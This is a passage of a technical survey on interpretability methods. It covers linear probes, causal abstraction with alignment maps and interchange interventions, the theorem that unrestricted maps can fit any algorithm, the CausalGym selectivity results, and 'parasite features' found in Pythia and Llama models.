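*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studied a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into many separate features, to compare the features the probe weighted with those the model used. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that the probe and the model shared changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random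 features. The probe was therefore partly reading features that the model used, but its weights alone didn't show which ones.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe that detects false premises in Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing what the probe had found changed the model's answer in three cases, no more than removing an unrelated token's direction did. The paper concludes that the representation is genuine but has no causal role in the false answers. Given Jiang's result, another explanation for the small effect is that the information survived in directions the probe didn't use.

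### What is available

Defenders of probing reply that decodability shows what information is available. Ravichander and colleagues accept this for vectors that will be the input to another model, because the contents of the vectors then matter regardless of how the original network used them. Usable information, which is defined relative to a stated class of predictors, makes this reply precise, provided that the class resembles the later model.

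Information that a network has but doesn't use may also matter after more training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* separates the information a model has from its ability to use it, and measures that ability by training the model further. Two versions of the language model OLMo, taken from different points in its training, both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same reinforcement learning their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The experiment used no decoding probe, so it doesn't show that a probe would have revealed this difference beforehand.

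Belinkov, a co-author of the control-dataset study, argues more firmly in his survey that probing can show that a representation correlates with a property, but "it does not tell us whether this property is involved" in the network's predictions. But the evidence he cites is mixed. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) found that the layers where probes do best aren't always the ones that matter most when a network is fine-tuned for the same task. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property was to extract, as measured by codelength, the more the network's predictions agreed with it.

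Ease of extraction may therefore be a better guide than accuracy to whether the network uses a property, but the evidence is still correlational. Belinkov points instead to methods that intervene on the network's representations. Some delete a property, and others replace its value with the value from a different input, as interchange interventions do in causal abstraction.

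## The same problem in causal abstraction: alignment maps that are too expressive

Causal abstraction compares a network with a proposed algorithm for how it solves a task. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. The method was meant to answer the complaint that probes only find correlations. If the network's output changes exactly as the algorithm's does, the network seems to be using the value and not just storing it.

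To make that change, the researcher has to know where the value is in the network's vectors. A trained function called the *alignment map* locates it, and this function raises the same question as a probe. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network.

### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = *a* + *b* and then S + *c*. An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 9. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but replaces its S, 1 + 2 = 3, with the S from the source, 4 + 5 = 9. The answer is then 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

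The same swap in the network should also give 12. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the part of the vector that supposedly holds S. She then runs it on the base, overwrites that part with the recorded values and runs the remaining layers. If the network instead computes T = *b* + *c* first and then *a* + T, swapping T should give 1 + 14 = 15.

Often no single number in the vector holds the value. Suppose the layer holds two numbers, (S + *c*, S − *c*), and the later layers output the first one. The base vector is (6, 0) and the source vector is (18, 0). Swapping the first number gives 18 and swapping the second gives 6, so neither swap gives 12. An alignment map that takes half the sum and half the difference turns the two vectors into (3, 3) and (9, 9), which are the values of S and *c*. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives (9, 3), which the map's inverse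 turns back into (12, 6), and the network outputs 12.

An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a vector as an equally long list of numbers, some of which the researcher assigns to the algorithm's variables. Most researchers have used linear maps, usually rotations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, the researcher freezes the network and trains the map by gradient descent to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of new input pairs for which the answers match. Like a probe, the map is a supervised model trained on a frozen network.

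### Why any algorithm can fit

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs have the same vector at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
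- The network already solves the task.

Under these conditions, and with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm that solves the task fits the network perfectly. The last of these conditions requires only that the algorithm give the same final answers as the network, so its intermediate steps can be anything.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Each input has its own vector, so the map can rewrite each vector as a list in which every number identifies the input. In the adding network, the base might become (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). Swapping the number assigned to S gives (42, 17), which no ordinary input produces. The 42 identifies the source, so S = 9, and the 17 identifies the base, so *c* = 3. The algorithm's answer is therefore 12. The map's inverse can be defined to send (42, 17) to any unused vector, including one that makes the remaining layers output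 12. The third condition guarantees that such vectors exist, and there are always enough unused ones. If a researcher had proposed T instead, the inverse would send (42, 17) to a vector that makes the network output 15.

The map therefore does the addition, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem proves that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

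### Untrained language models

Their experiments tested whether expressive maps can learn such alignments in practice. The nonlinear maps were reversible networks, which are invertible by design and become more expressive with more layers.

In the first task, a three-layer MLP had to decide whether the statements "*x*₁ equals *x*₂" and "*x*₃ equals *x*₄" are both true or both false, where each *x* is a list of four numbers. For an algorithm that computes the two equalities and then compares them, linear maps were much less accurate at the third layer than at the first. This would suggest that the early layers hold the two equalities in a form that the third layer loses. With a nonlinear map, the drop disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. On an MLP with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

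The second task was indirect object identification. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task in training, but with a nonlinear map, all four reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy with their initial random weights. The two smallest scored lower after training than before, perhaps because training had bunched their vectors together and made them harder for the map to tell apart.

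On the 410-million-parameter model, the result depended on the map's complexity and the stage of training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

- An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including step 0.
- A four-layer map was similar except for a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been ignoring context and predicting words mainly from their frequency.
- Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training.
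- A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

When interchange-intervention accuracy is higher than the network's own accuracy, the map must be supplying some of the answer. An untrained model can't pick the right name, so if it does so after every swap, the map has learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Probes lack this check because there is no network output to compare theirs with.

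Two other results show the limits of these maps. On the equality task, no map got above roughly 50% for an algorithm that copies *x*₁ and computes everything else in one step. A nonlinear map could fit more than 99% of 1,000 training examples of that algorithm, but no more than 55% of 1,280,000. In the task with names, the map failed on new pairs when no name appeared in both the training and the test data, so its perfect scores depended on having seen the names before. One likely reason is that the vector that makes an untrained model output "Juana" is arbitrary, so the map has to learn each name's vector separately.

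### Probes and maps side by side

The theorem and the experiments with untrained models both have counterparts in the debate about probes:

| | Probe | Alignment map |
|---|---|---|
| What it trains to do | Predict a property from the vector | Make the network's answer after a swap match the algorithm's |
| Score | Accuracy | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
| With no limit on expressivity | Can learn any property that the input determines | Can fit any algorithm that solves the task |
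| Main condition | Every input has its own vector | The same, and every output is reachable from every layer |
| On an untrained network | 93.8% on tagging, against 97.0% for the best trained network | 100% on the task with two names |
| Usual restriction | Linear probe | Rotation |

Tiago Pimentel co-wrote the 2020 argument about BERT and the 2025 theorem. Both start from the property that every input has its own vector. The theorem uses this property to prove that the alignment map always has enough information to run the algorithm itself.

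Sutter and colleagues compare the debate about alignment maps to the one about probes, which they write "was never solved". Their dilemma is that a linear map may miss algorithms whose variables the network stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map fits everything. Each proposal for judging probes suggests a way to judge maps, but researchers have tried some of these ways much more than others.

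### Control tasks for interventions

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) had already adapted control tasks and selectivity to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, each with pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They compared seven methods on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

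Each method supplies one direction *a* of length 1, and the intervention gives the base vector the source's value along that direction:

*h*′ = *h*(base) + ((*h*(source) − *h*(base)) · *a*) *a*

DAS and a linear probe both learn a single direction. DAS trains it on the network's output after the swap, whereas the probe trains it to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, without using the network's output.

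Arora and colleagues score an intervention by its log odds ratio. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is five times as likely as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. For the control task, they keep the sentences but replace the two expected words with "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. These are averages over all 29 tasks:

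| Parameters | DAS: effect | Probe: effect | DAS: selectivity | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS has about three times the effect of the probe on every model, but it is less selective than the probe on models with 160 million parameters or more. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from being trained on the network's output. DAS also had an effect in the 1-billion-parameter model before that model was trained.

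The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect on the real task, which can happen only if its effect on the control task was sometimes negative. Negative control scores inflate selectivity, as with the probes for word frequency, but the difference here is small and doesn't explain why DAS loses so much more.

Hewitt and Liang's control puts words into arbitrary groups, whereas Arora and colleagues keep the singular and plural groups and change only the words that the network should produce. (They explain that they couldn't copy the original design because the input words in their tasks already determine the label.) A high control score therefore shows that the map can connect a real distinction in the network to an unrelated output, but not whether the map could also create a distinction that the network lacks.

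### Codelength and complexity

A researcher could in principle compute a codelength for an alignment map, using the map in place of the probe and the algorithm's answers after each swap in place of the labels.

Sutter and colleagues mention description length as one of the answers from the probing debate, but they don't apply it to maps. Judging by their results, a map for the algorithm that copies *x*₁ would save almost nothing over the uniform code, which uses at most one bit for each true-or-false answer, because the map is right only about half the time on new pairs. Its memorised fit to 1,000 examples therefore wouldn't mislead anyone. The untrained language models would probably have longer codes than the trained one, because the map would have to learn more about how to produce each name.

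They did study how accuracy changes with complexity, by varying the number of layers in the map, their size and how many numbers each swap replaces. The resulting curves correspond to those in *Pareto Probing*. With an eight-layer map, the trained and untrained versions of the 410-million-parameter model reach about the same accuracy, while with a linear map only the trained one does well, so the simple end of the curve is the informative one.

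Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding in that model, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. The curve also doesn't show how complex a map to allow. If a slightly more complex map does much better, it may have found a variable that the simpler map missed, or it may be performing some of the computation itself.

### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues define abstraction relative to a stated class of maps, just as usable information is defined relative to a class of predictors. If the class contains only the identity map, each variable must have its own neurons. If it contains rotations, a variable can lie along any direction. If it contains every invertible function, the theorem applies.

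As with probes, the researcher then has to justify the class of maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence for nonlinear encoding in neural networks. One is the RBF structural probe, but a linear probe could have found the same trees. Another found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two directions instead of one, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains it, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as linear.

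The lack of known counterexamples in large models is also weak evidence for linear encoding, because most researchers have searched with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case. Researchers with a reason to expect linear encoding can use a linear map, and others have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

### A map also writes

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions helps less than restricting probes in the same way. A probe only reads the vector, while a map also writes back a new value, which the rest of the network then uses. A linear map can therefore give misleading results even when the network does encode the property that the map reads.

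*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Its example is a made-up grammar rule in which a verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one, so that "the woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But suppose a layer holds two values. The first is the subject's gender, −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, which nothing later in the network uses. The second is the subject's grammatical number, −1 for singular, and the network outputs "are" if this value is above zero.

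Now take a direction halfway between the two, *a* = (1, 1)/√2, and use it for swaps in which every subject is singular:

| Base | Source | Vector after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the made-up rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (−2, −1) | Woman (2, −1) | (0, 1) | are | are |
| Woman (2, −1) | Man (−2, −1) | (0, −3) | is | is |
| Man (−2, −1) | Another man (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | is | is |
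| Woman (2, −1) | Another woman (2, −1) | (2, −1) | is | are |

In the first two rows, the verb follows the source's gender exactly as the rule requires, although this network never uses gender. The map has combined a direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*.

They prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever a network has one direction of each kind and the inputs form tight enough groups. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The last row of the table shows that the theorem needs one more condition. Swapping two identical vectors changes nothing, so an algorithm can match the network on every pair only if the network gives the algorithm's answers without any swap. The 2025 theorem includes this condition, but the later one doesn't. Testing pairs with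 the same value of the variable would therefore expose the made-up rule.

The experiments used a map barely more expressive than a rotation. It rotates the whole vector and then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two numbers of the result. On Pythia 1B, this map had a strong effect on the made-up gender rule in many layers, while the plain rotation had a weaker effect.

Their other case is harder to dismiss, because the algorithm is plausible and the network does solve the task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that the model keeps a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 = 91 the variable is 1, and for 18 + 11 = 29 it is 0. Swapping the 0 from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more expressive map succeeded.

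To interpret the map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts to points across its two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, and moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. The original inputs all lay in the middle, where the answer didn't change, so the carry didn't seem to have any effect through that plane in normal use. In subject-verb agreement, a comparison task, the inputs already lay in the region that produced their own verb form.

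When they also deleted the plane, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% (± 0.13) after deleting random planes. They take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, but add that networks can compensate for missing parts. Jiang's experiments are another reason for caution, because deleting one direction often left a second copy of a property the network certainly needed. The arrangement of the inputs in the plane is therefore better evidence than the deletion.

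Makelov and colleagues raised a similar objection to alignment maps in 2024, when they described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap activates a direction that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't always a mistake, because a network may store a property partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues answer that a parasite feature is a mistake because its two directions are causally unrelated, but they concede that causal unrelatedness is hard to define inside a network. Grammar shows that gender and verb number are unrelated. When adding numbers, however, whether to carry affects the tens digit, so their argument there depends on the geometry of one plane in one layer.

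Another of their tests supports this. Using the same carry signal, the map could also learn to change the answer by amounts other than 10. No addition algorithm does that, so the test works much like a control task with an arbitrary output. The map's ability to change the answer by exactly 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model carries in this way.
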